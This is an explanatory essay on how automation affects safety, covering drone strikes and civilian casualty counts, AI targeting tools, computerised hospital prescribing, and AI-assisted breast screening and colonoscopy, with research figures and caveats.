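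Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a phrase that suggested ground-based missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that pointed instead to a single Kuwaiti fighter that had been responding to Iranian drones.

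On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. The US military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, as Slayton reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). The full investigation is still open.

None of these accounts establishes automation as a cause. If the reports about the Kuwaiti fighter are right, one crewed aircraft shot down more friendly jets in a single incident than Patriot did during the entire 2003 invasion. People also misidentify aircraft when the sky is full of friendly jets and hostile drones, so any estimate of the harm added by automated air defence has to use the human error rate as its baseline.

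## Armed drones: safety for the crew and risk for people on the ground

An armed drone is an aircraft whose pilot sits somewhere else. The MQ-9 Reaper, the main American model, can circle over a target for many hours, send video to its crew and fire Hellfire missiles. A pilot and a sensor operator control it by satellite, often from a base in Nevada, while analysts and commanders elsewhere watch the same video.

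An armed drone keeps its crew out of danger and, unlike Patriot in its automatic mode, leaves the decision to kill with people. Its effect on safety therefore depends mainly on how people behave when they can attack without risking their own aircrew. The United States armed its first drones after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and has since used them in its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and against al-Qaeda and its allies in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen.

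### The duty to spare soldiers needless danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known moral case for drones in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that a commander who gives a soldier a worthwhile task must not expose that soldier to a deadly risk that does not help accomplish it. An army should not send a person to defuse a bomb by hand if a robot can do it just as well. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to send a pilot who might be shot down if a pilot in Nevada can carry out a justified strike just as well. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes Strawser describing drones as one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

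The duty applies only if the strike itself is just and the drone doesn't make it harder to tell fighters from civilians. Defenders of drones think they make this distinction easier. A drone can watch a house until the children have left, while a jet pilot who is low on fuel may have only minutes. Nobody is shooting at the drone's crew, so they don't have to fire first to save themselves.

Some casualty counts seem to support this. Opinio Juris' *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (2013) cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organisation whose estimates of civilian deaths tend to be the highest. Between January 2012 and July 2013, the Bureau recorded about 65 drone strikes in Pakistan that killed at least 308 people, and counted only four of the dead as civilians.

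### Moving the risk to civilians

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that soldiers may justifiably kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong because each side threatens the other. If one side fights without danger to itself, this justification weakens, and that side's attacks come to resemble policing, which requires evidence against the particular person. Kahn also worried that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers will attack civilians instead.

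Artillery crews and high-altitude bomber pilots also kill people who cannot hit back, so Kahn's argument, if it works, condemns much more than drones. Many drone strikes also protect people in danger, such as a patrol on the ground. His argument is strongest against strikes on suspects far from any battlefield, where the attacker can seldom claim to be defending troops nearby.

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw argued that Western governments lose support when their soldiers die, so they choose tactics that keep soldiers safe even if those tactics endanger more civilians. He called this risk-transfer war. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many air defences. NATO lost no aircrew in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from NATO's bombing.

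Whether a drone transfers risk in this way depends on what it replaces. Crews of high-altitude bombers were already fairly safe, so replacing them with a drone changes little for the crew or for people on the ground. Soldiers on a raid face far more danger, but they can look at people up close and take prisoners, which a drone cannot do. Raids also go wrong, however, and soldiers under fire may call in an air strike.

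A fall in total deaths might not be enough to justify using armed drones. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, write about weapons that choose their own targets, but their test is also useful for drones. They start from the view in just war theory that adding up benefits to some people is not enough to justify harming others, and ask whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. They think some autonomous weapons would pass. A drone that made both soldiers and civilians safer would pass easily. If a drone saved ten pilots but led to the deaths of five more villagers, total deaths would fall, but the villagers would have a strong complaint.

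### Counting civilian deaths in Pakistan

American officials long described the harm to civilians as tiny. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" in about a year. Lawfare compares this with the Bureau's estimates of 84 to 193 civilian deaths in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011.

In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) compared the independent counts for Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. Lewis had earlier studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military.

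| Source | Strikes | Civilians killed, minimum | Strikes that killed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 383 | 416 | 20% |
| New America Foundation, confirmed civilians only | 370 | 258 | 9% |
| New America Foundation, adding people of unknown status | 370 | 456 | 20% |
| Pakistani government, as told to the UN | not given | 400, and probably 200 more | not given |

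The Bureau's upper estimate was 951. The two New America rows describe the same strikes, but the first omits 198 people whom the foundation could not classify. Lewis and Vavrichek added them because the laws of war presume that a person of uncertain status is a civilian. With those people included, the independent minimums are close. But the Bureau and New America both rely heavily on press reports, and few journalists could reach the areas where the strikes took place.

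The figure of four civilians among 308 dead also deserves some caution because it is a minimum, and minimum counts of civilians tend to leave out doubtful cases. In July 2012, CNN reported a civilian death rate at or close to zero, but Lewis and Vavrichek found that the rate was higher than in the previous two years once they included people of unknown status.

A government with cameras over the target can count fewer civilian deaths than journalists who were not there, because a crew that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will also record the death as a fighter's. After an air strike at Deh Bala in Afghanistan in July 2008, a US military spokesman denied that the strike had harmed any civilians. Local people then identified the bodies, and an American inquiry confirmed dozens of casualties among people walking to a wedding. In Pakistan, the United States had few people on the ground who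 could correct such a mistake.

In 2016 the White House released its own estimate of how many civilians were killed by strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015. PKSOI's *Drone Case Study* (2020) gives that estimate as at most 116. The Bureau's minimum estimate for Pakistan alone, up to 2013, is about twice that.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Casualty counts from Pakistan can't show whether crewed aircraft would have harmed fewer civilians. Lewis compared the two in Afghanistan, using classified military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013), by the geographer Derek Gregory, reproduces the public summary. Drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but caused about the same number per incident.

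The Guardian misreported Lewis's finding as ten times more civilian casualties from drones. Lewis later explained his terms to Gregory, who published the explanation in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. So a drone strike was ten times as likely as a strike by a crewed aircraft to harm civilians, but when strikes did harm them, drones and crewed aircraft caused a similar number of casualties on average.

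Drones accounted for only about 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time. If drones also accounted for that share of engagements, a tenfold risk means they caused a little over a third of the incidents and crewed aircraft caused the rest.

Lewis attributed part of the difference to a lack of training. Drone crews and analysts had been taught little about how to avoid harming civilians, and demand for drones was so high that commanders were reluctant to take crews off missions to train them. The military could correct this without giving up drones. Lewis did not expect the same ratio in other places or years.

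The data remain classified, so outsiders cannot check whether drones and jets had comparable missions. If commanders sent drones mainly after individuals in villages and jets mainly to help troops in open country, the difference in targets could explain much of the gap. The categories also overlap, because crewed aircraft often attack what a drone has found. In February 2010, in Uruzgan province, a Predator crew mistook three vehicles full of civilians for a Taliban convoy, and helicopters then attacked them. If strikes are classified by the aircraft that fired, this one counts against crewed aircraft.

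An analysis on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations found an even larger ratio, with drone strikes roughly thirty times as likely as crewed air strikes to kill a civilian. It is weaker evidence because it compares different wars, setting American drone strikes against crewed air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. For Iraq and Syria, it averaged the Pentagon's estimates of civilian deaths with those of the monitoring group Airwars, which are much higher. Airwars (2023) had recorded at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's campaign, while the coalition admitted 1,437. If Airwars is more accurate, crewed aircraft killed more civilians than the analysis assumed, and the ratio is smaller.

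This evidence does not show that drones are inherently less precise. In Pakistan, by the Bureau's count, the share of strikes that killed civilians fell from 64 percent before 2008 to 34 percent in 2008–09 and about 13 percent from 2010. CNA, the research organisation that published Lewis's later work, also found that drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. Such large differences between campaigns that used similar aircraft suggest that the rules, intelligence and training behind a strike matter more than where the pilot sits. They also weaken the claim that drones inherently spare civilians.

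### What distance does to the crew

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that people who kill by remote control might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. On this view, a crew who see only shapes on a screen will find it too easy to fire.

Gregory thinks the danger lies in feeling too close. Drone crews often claim to be eighteen inches from the battle, the distance from eye to screen. They watch the same patch of ground for hours, listen to the soldiers they are protecting and come to feel responsible for them. He thinks this inclines them to see any Afghan near those soldiers as a threat. The Uruzgan case fits his account. American special forces were operating nearby, and the Predator crew interpreted the movements of two vehicles as preparation for an attack. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was hostile too. The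 helicopters killed between 15 and 21 civilians. But we can't tell from a single case how often this happens, and soldiers on the ground make similar mistakes.

Studies of crews' mental health give some indirect evidence. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) describes a survey of 1,084 operators, about 4.3 percent of whom reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. This is lower than the 10 to 18 percent researchers had found among troops returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of under 1 percent in drone operators' medical records.

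*Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental health problems, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, past deployments and earlier diagnoses. Medical records may understate the problem in both groups, since a pilot who reports an illness can lose permission to fly.

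Drones make their crews much safer by removing the danger of being shot down or captured. Crews still suffer psychological distress, at levels that seem similar to those of other military pilots. This distress is evidence against the idea that killing by drone feels like a game, though a crew that takes killing very seriously can still misjudge who they are looking at.

### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and roughly 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that in 36 hours American forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, came up repeatedly.

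On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reapers were watching a compound that the military linked to Islamic State. At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and its occupants collected a bag from a man inside. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was running errands.

At 11:19 men unloaded bags and jugs from the car, and at about the same time the watchers received a report that an Islamic State leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with objects that the watchers took for explosives. An official later told investigators that the driver, Ahmadi, had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly". According to Airwars, The New York Times found that these activities were typical of Ahmadi's working day, when he collected water for distributing aid.

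At 4:51 p.m., Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport and closer to it than he had been all day. The strike team saw a parked car and two men, and fired two minutes later. They had set the missile to explode inside the car to limit the damage around it. It killed ten civilians. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* lists them: Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children aged two to seven.

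Trees and an overhanging roof had hidden part of the courtyard. When the team reviewed the video, they found a few partly obscured figures moving. The Washington Times (2021) reports that a child was visible minutes before the strike.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Janes reports that Said had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but the mistake was connecting it to that house and car.

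The strike met most of the conditions that should make drones safer. The crew were in no danger, and several aircraft were watching over a period of eight hours. But the video helped very little, because the watchers had decided early on what they were seeing, and almost anything a man does with a car full of containers could also be preparation for a bombing. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do. Watching Ahmadi for several days might have shown that he did much the same every day.

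The crew was physically safe but still under pressure. The people they were protecting had lost 13 comrades three days earlier, and waiting could have let a real bomb reach the airport. A jet pilot would have faced the same pressure with less information. Soldiers could have stopped and searched the car, at great risk to themselves if it had carried a bomb. As a defensive measure, the military could also have closed the airport gates, as it did at times during those days. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* suggests that policymakers might conclude from the strike that they should launch fewer strikes and rely more on defences.

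The military was slow to recognise its mistake. A large fireball after the explosion seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb, but a propane tank was the most likely cause. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that Central Command soon knew civilians might have died, and McKenzie said it had publicly acknowledged the possibility after about six hours. But three days after the strike, the most senior US officer still called it "righteous". McKenzie admitted the error on 17 September, after reporters had visited the house and The New York Times had published its own investigation.

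Reporters could reach the house because it was in the middle of Kabul. Had the house been in a remote valley, the official record might well have shown two dead militants and no civilians. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) notes that even in this case, the newspaper had to sue before the military released 66 partly blacked-out pages of its investigation.

Said recommended that the military adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias, share information better during strikes, and review how crews check for civilians. Later strikes had mixed results. In July 2022 the United States killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on a balcony in Kabul after months of surveillance, and reported no civilian deaths. In May 2023 it announced a strike on a senior al-Qaeda figure in Syria. Rescuers said the dead man was Lutfi Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and American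 officials later lost confidence that they had hit the right person.

### Whether safer force means more force

Drones could also expose people on the ground to more strikes if governments use force more readily when their own crews are safe. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) used survey experiments to test public opinion on this. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites their book among the research showing that Americans are more willing to support sending drones than crewed forces. Such results show that drones make it politically easier to use force, but not how many more strikes follow, because answering a survey question about an imaginary mission is much easier than ordering a real attack.

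Lin-Greenberg studied what happens after a drone is lost. He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them at random into seven teams, and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three learned that it had carried a crew of four, who had all died.

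None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike in return, while all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost crewed aircraft. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A separate survey of 158 military officers also found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

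Real crises have followed the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019 President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been aboard the American drone that Iran destroyed.

Drones may therefore make small uses of force more common and large wars less likely. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot at drones because they expected little retaliation. His results apply to disputes between states. They don't show that drones reduce the danger to people living under strikes on militants, because those people can't escalate the way a state can.

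The Pakistan campaign shows what a rise in the number of strikes can do. The Bureau's minimum figures give about 167 civilian deaths in 51 strikes under President Bush, and about 249 in the 332 strikes from President Obama's arrival to the end of 2013. In the terms of the net-risk formula, the rate of harm fell while exposure rose:

Under Bush: 51 strikes × 3.3 deaths per strike ≈ 167

Under Obama: 332 strikes × 0.75 deaths per strike ≈ 249

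The average strike killed 77 percent fewer civilians, but total civilian deaths rose by about half because the number of strikes grew more than sixfold. At the lower rate per strike, any growth beyond a little more than fourfold would have increased total deaths.

Both presidents used drones, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of having them. That effect depends on what the United States would have done without drones. If it would have left the militants alone, E0 in the formula is zero and every civilian death from a strike is additional harm, which has to be weighed against the deaths those militants would have caused. If it would have launched a ground offensive or bombed from jets, drones may have saved many lives. Nobody knows which it would have done, so estimates of the drone campaign's net effect differ mostly in their assumptions.

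### Short-range drones in Ukraine

A Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has brought into common use a small armed drone that costs a few hundred dollars. It carries a camera and an explosive, and its pilot, watching through goggles, flies it into the target. Russia and Ukraine both use these drones in huge numbers.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported in January 2026 that short-range drones had killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 during 2025, more than double the 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. These drones caused nearly a quarter of the civilian deaths the mission recorded in 2025. According to its earlier figures, which run to April 2025, 89 percent of civilian casualties from short-range drones were in territory held by Ukraine.

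A pilot with a live picture should be able to tell a bus from an armoured vehicle. Some of these casualties were probably still mistakes, but others were deliberate. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians. A drone's camera can help a crew either avoid or kill passers-by, so its precision reduces harm only when the crew intends to.

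Neither army publishes how many drones it flies or what they target, so nobody can calculate the harm per attack. It could be lower than with the artillery that drones have partly replaced, since unguided shells also hit homes. But drones are cheap enough for an army to attack single cars and pedestrians, which would rarely have been worth a shell.

Distance also protects these pilots much less than it protects a crew in Nevada. They usually work within a few kilometres of the front, and each army searches for the other's pilots. Jamming can break the radio link, so manufacturers have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view after the link is lost.

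### AI tools that propose targets

Drones, satellites and intercepted calls produce far more material than analysts can examine, and armed forces now use AI to search it for possible targets. These tools take over part of the work of identifying targets, which drones had left to people, even where a person must approve each strike.

Militaries have disclosed some of their uses of software to identify targets. The Israeli military said in 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza, and that analysts then reviewed them. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked the software's proposals.

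Lavender, another Israeli system, is much more disputed. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some of his sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although an earlier sample had shown that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

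If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and a 20-second check would have caught few of them. Like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, the reviewers would have had a classification to approve and little independent information to test it against. If the military's account is right, the same error rate would matter much less, because analysts would have removed many of the wrong names. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without records of how long the reviews took and how many names analysts rejected.

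It is also hard to separate the harm caused by the software from the harm caused by its users. Abraham's sources said that commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single low-ranking militant, though the military disputes this. People set such limits, and strikes carried out under them would kill many bystanders even if every name on the list were correct.

The strongest argument for these tools is that they could make fewer mistakes than tired analysts working through the same material. But if a tool halved the share of wrong targets and let the same staff approve ten times as many targets, five times as many people would die by mistake. A military that reported only its error rate could still describe this as an improvement.

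## Hospitals: computer ordering and AI detection

Researchers still disagree about how many civilians drones have killed. Hospitals keep much better records, so they can more easily see whether patients did better or worse after a hospital adopted a new safety system, though they can't always tell why.

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Many errors involved drugs. Doctors wrote prescriptions by hand, and a nurse or pharmacist could misread the name or the dose. With computerised physician order entry, the doctor enters the order on a screen instead. The order is legible, the program can reject it if it is incomplete, and many versions warn about allergies or excessive doses.

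### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised prescribing in 2002 to reduce errors and deaths. The rollout took six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died, or 2.8 percent. In the 5 months after it, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57 percent. At the old rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for how ill the children were and for other differences, the odds of death were more than three times as high as before.

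Han and colleagues proposed delay as the explanation, rather than wrong drugs or doses. A few minutes can matter a great deal to a child in shock. Doctors had previously ordered drugs while a child was still on the way to the hospital, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order also took longer than writing one, which kept doctors at the computer and away from the child. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, point out that the hospital moved drugs from the bedside to its pharmacy at the same time.

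Such a large increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot prove that the delays caused it. The study covered only five months after the change, so seasonal infections may have contributed. It also included only children transferred from other hospitals.

Two other American children's hospitals later introduced software from the same supplier without a rise in deaths. Del Beccaro and colleagues studied intensive care in Seattle for 13 months before and after the change, and Longhurst and colleagues (2010) studied the children's hospital at Stanford. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* reports the Seattle results and cites a second study of children's intensive care that found no significant change.

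| Hospital | Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.8% | 6.57% | Significant rise |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.46% | No significant change |
| Stanford | All children in the hospital | 1.01 per 100 discharges | 0.72 per 100 discharges | Fall of 20% after adjustment |

The Stanford result is less certain than it looks, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 40 percent. The hospital also improved its care in other ways during the period before the change, which lasted almost seven years.

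The software was similar, so the main difference was probably how the hospitals introduced it. Seattle had prepared order sets for intensive care, ready-made groups of the orders a condition usually requires, which a doctor can place with a few clicks. Pittsburgh had none when it switched, so doctors had to enter each order separately. Stanford adapted the software to the way its staff worked, and by the time it switched in late 2007, it could learn from the other two hospitals. *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (Sittig, Ash and Zhang, 2006) had already offered practical advice based on Pittsburgh's experience. However, nobody has tested these differences one at a time, and the three studies covered different groups of patients.

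### New prescribing errors

Computerised prescribing can also cause the kind of error it is supposed to prevent. Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed staff at a large American teaching hospital and surveyed 261 of its junior doctors for *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005). They identified 22 ways the hospital's system made medication errors more likely.

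One screen, for example, listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked. If the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, some doctors assumed 10 milligrams was the usual dose, even when patients normally needed 20 or 30. A doctor might have to open up to 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking. To change a dose, a doctor had to order the new dose and cancel the old one separately. A doctor who forgot to cancel the old dose left the patient with both.

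Koppel and colleagues relied largely on what staff told them. They did not count injuries or compare the system with paper prescribing, so their list shows how computerised prescribing can go wrong, but not whether it causes more harm than it prevents. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, compared the two methods in a London intensive care unit and found errors in 6.7 percent of handwritten prescriptions and 4.8 percent of computerised ones. But three of the computerised errors could have killed or permanently injured a patient if nobody had caught them.

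The wider evidence favours computer ordering, at least for adults. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* combined studies from acute care hospitals and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computer ordering as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Only six studies measured injuries, and most of the research compared hospitals before and after the change, as in Pittsburgh. The analysis excluded children, for whom the evidence is weaker. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, describes a study in which serious errors reaching hospitalised children fell but injuries from drugs did not. Wrong doses, the most common type of error in children, were as frequent as before.

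A hospital that counted only prescribing errors could therefore have judged a system a success while patients were dying from delays. In the net-risk formula, b was probably positive in Pittsburgh, but n may have been much larger.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Computerised prescribing transmits a doctor's decision, while AI that reads medical images influences the decision itself, so the AI's effect depends on how doctors respond to it as well as on its accuracy.

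The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

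*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, collects the figures from all three of the trial's reports.

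| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers while doing a little over half as much reading, and they did not raise more false alarms. They used the AI throughout, so these results include any harm that automation bias or complacency caused during the trial.

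The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The press release on ecancer says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. Interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which is encouraging, but the trial did not formally test those differences.

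Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared in the next two years. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have come to light later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill, so finding them would have led only to unnecessary treatment. The higher share of cancers found does not show how many were harmless, because harmless cancers also count as successes in that calculation. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

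The trial's way of saving work also creates a new risk. If the software wrongly gives a woman a low score, only one radiologist reads her mammogram, probably without a mark pointing to the tumour. Two radiologists can also miss the same tumour, but they don't both depend on one program. A software update that produced wrong scores could cause the same failure at every clinic using the program at once. MASAI found no sign of such a problem, but it tested a single AI system in one country.

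### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the video as the doctor works. Researchers usually judge how well this works by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

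*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports an average detection rate of 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without it across 44 randomised trials. In one of the larger trials that Sánchez describes, the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Neither of the two trials he reviewed measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly use AI perform when it is switched off. Four Polish centres had begun using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked back at 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 doctors. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

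In the roughly three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the roughly three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

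As in Pittsburgh, the before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations, the most important being that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

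The results on days with AI do not rule out these explanations. The detection rate was 25.3 percent, also lower than before AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. Different patients or hurried examinations would reduce detection on all days. Detection would also fall on all days if doctors had begun to look less carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The fall also varied widely among the doctors, averaging 15.1 points for the five women and 2.9 points for the fourteen men. That gap could be due to chance, and may reflect a few individuals rather than a difference between women and men. In The Hospitalist, a doctor points out that the study had fewer than 100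 examinations per doctor on average, and that with so few, his own rate could vary by 8 percent or more by chance.

Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, before (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). If doctors became less thorough, they may mainly have missed growths that posed little immediate danger. The same caution applies to the benefits of AI, which also mainly helps with small adenomas.

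Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. A doctor who has got used to on-screen markers may search less actively when there are none, and could perhaps recover quickly, whereas one who has lost the skill would need retraining. The study cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

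### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias can harm patients while the AI is in use, even if clinicians have lost no skill. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez reviews, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

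| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice. Both columns come from readings with suggestions, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have done without them. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a working screening system's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

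In a smaller experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. In cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent with the AI and 71 percent without it. They apparently treated the lack of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

That is a loss of 32 percentage points, but only on cancers the AI misses. If the AI missed one cancer in ten, readers would miss about 3.2 more cancers in every 100. The AI would offset this by helping them find an additional 3.6 percent of the other 90. The experiment contained an unusually large share of AI errors, so the loss in practice may be smaller. In MASAI, any such losses were smaller than the gains.

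Teaching doctors about AI may not prevent these mistakes. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through written cases with a chatbot's advice. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of the cases reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect them, but because every participant had taken it, the trial could not show whether it helped. People can mislead doctors as well. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, it reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount.

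### How strong is the evidence for deskilling?

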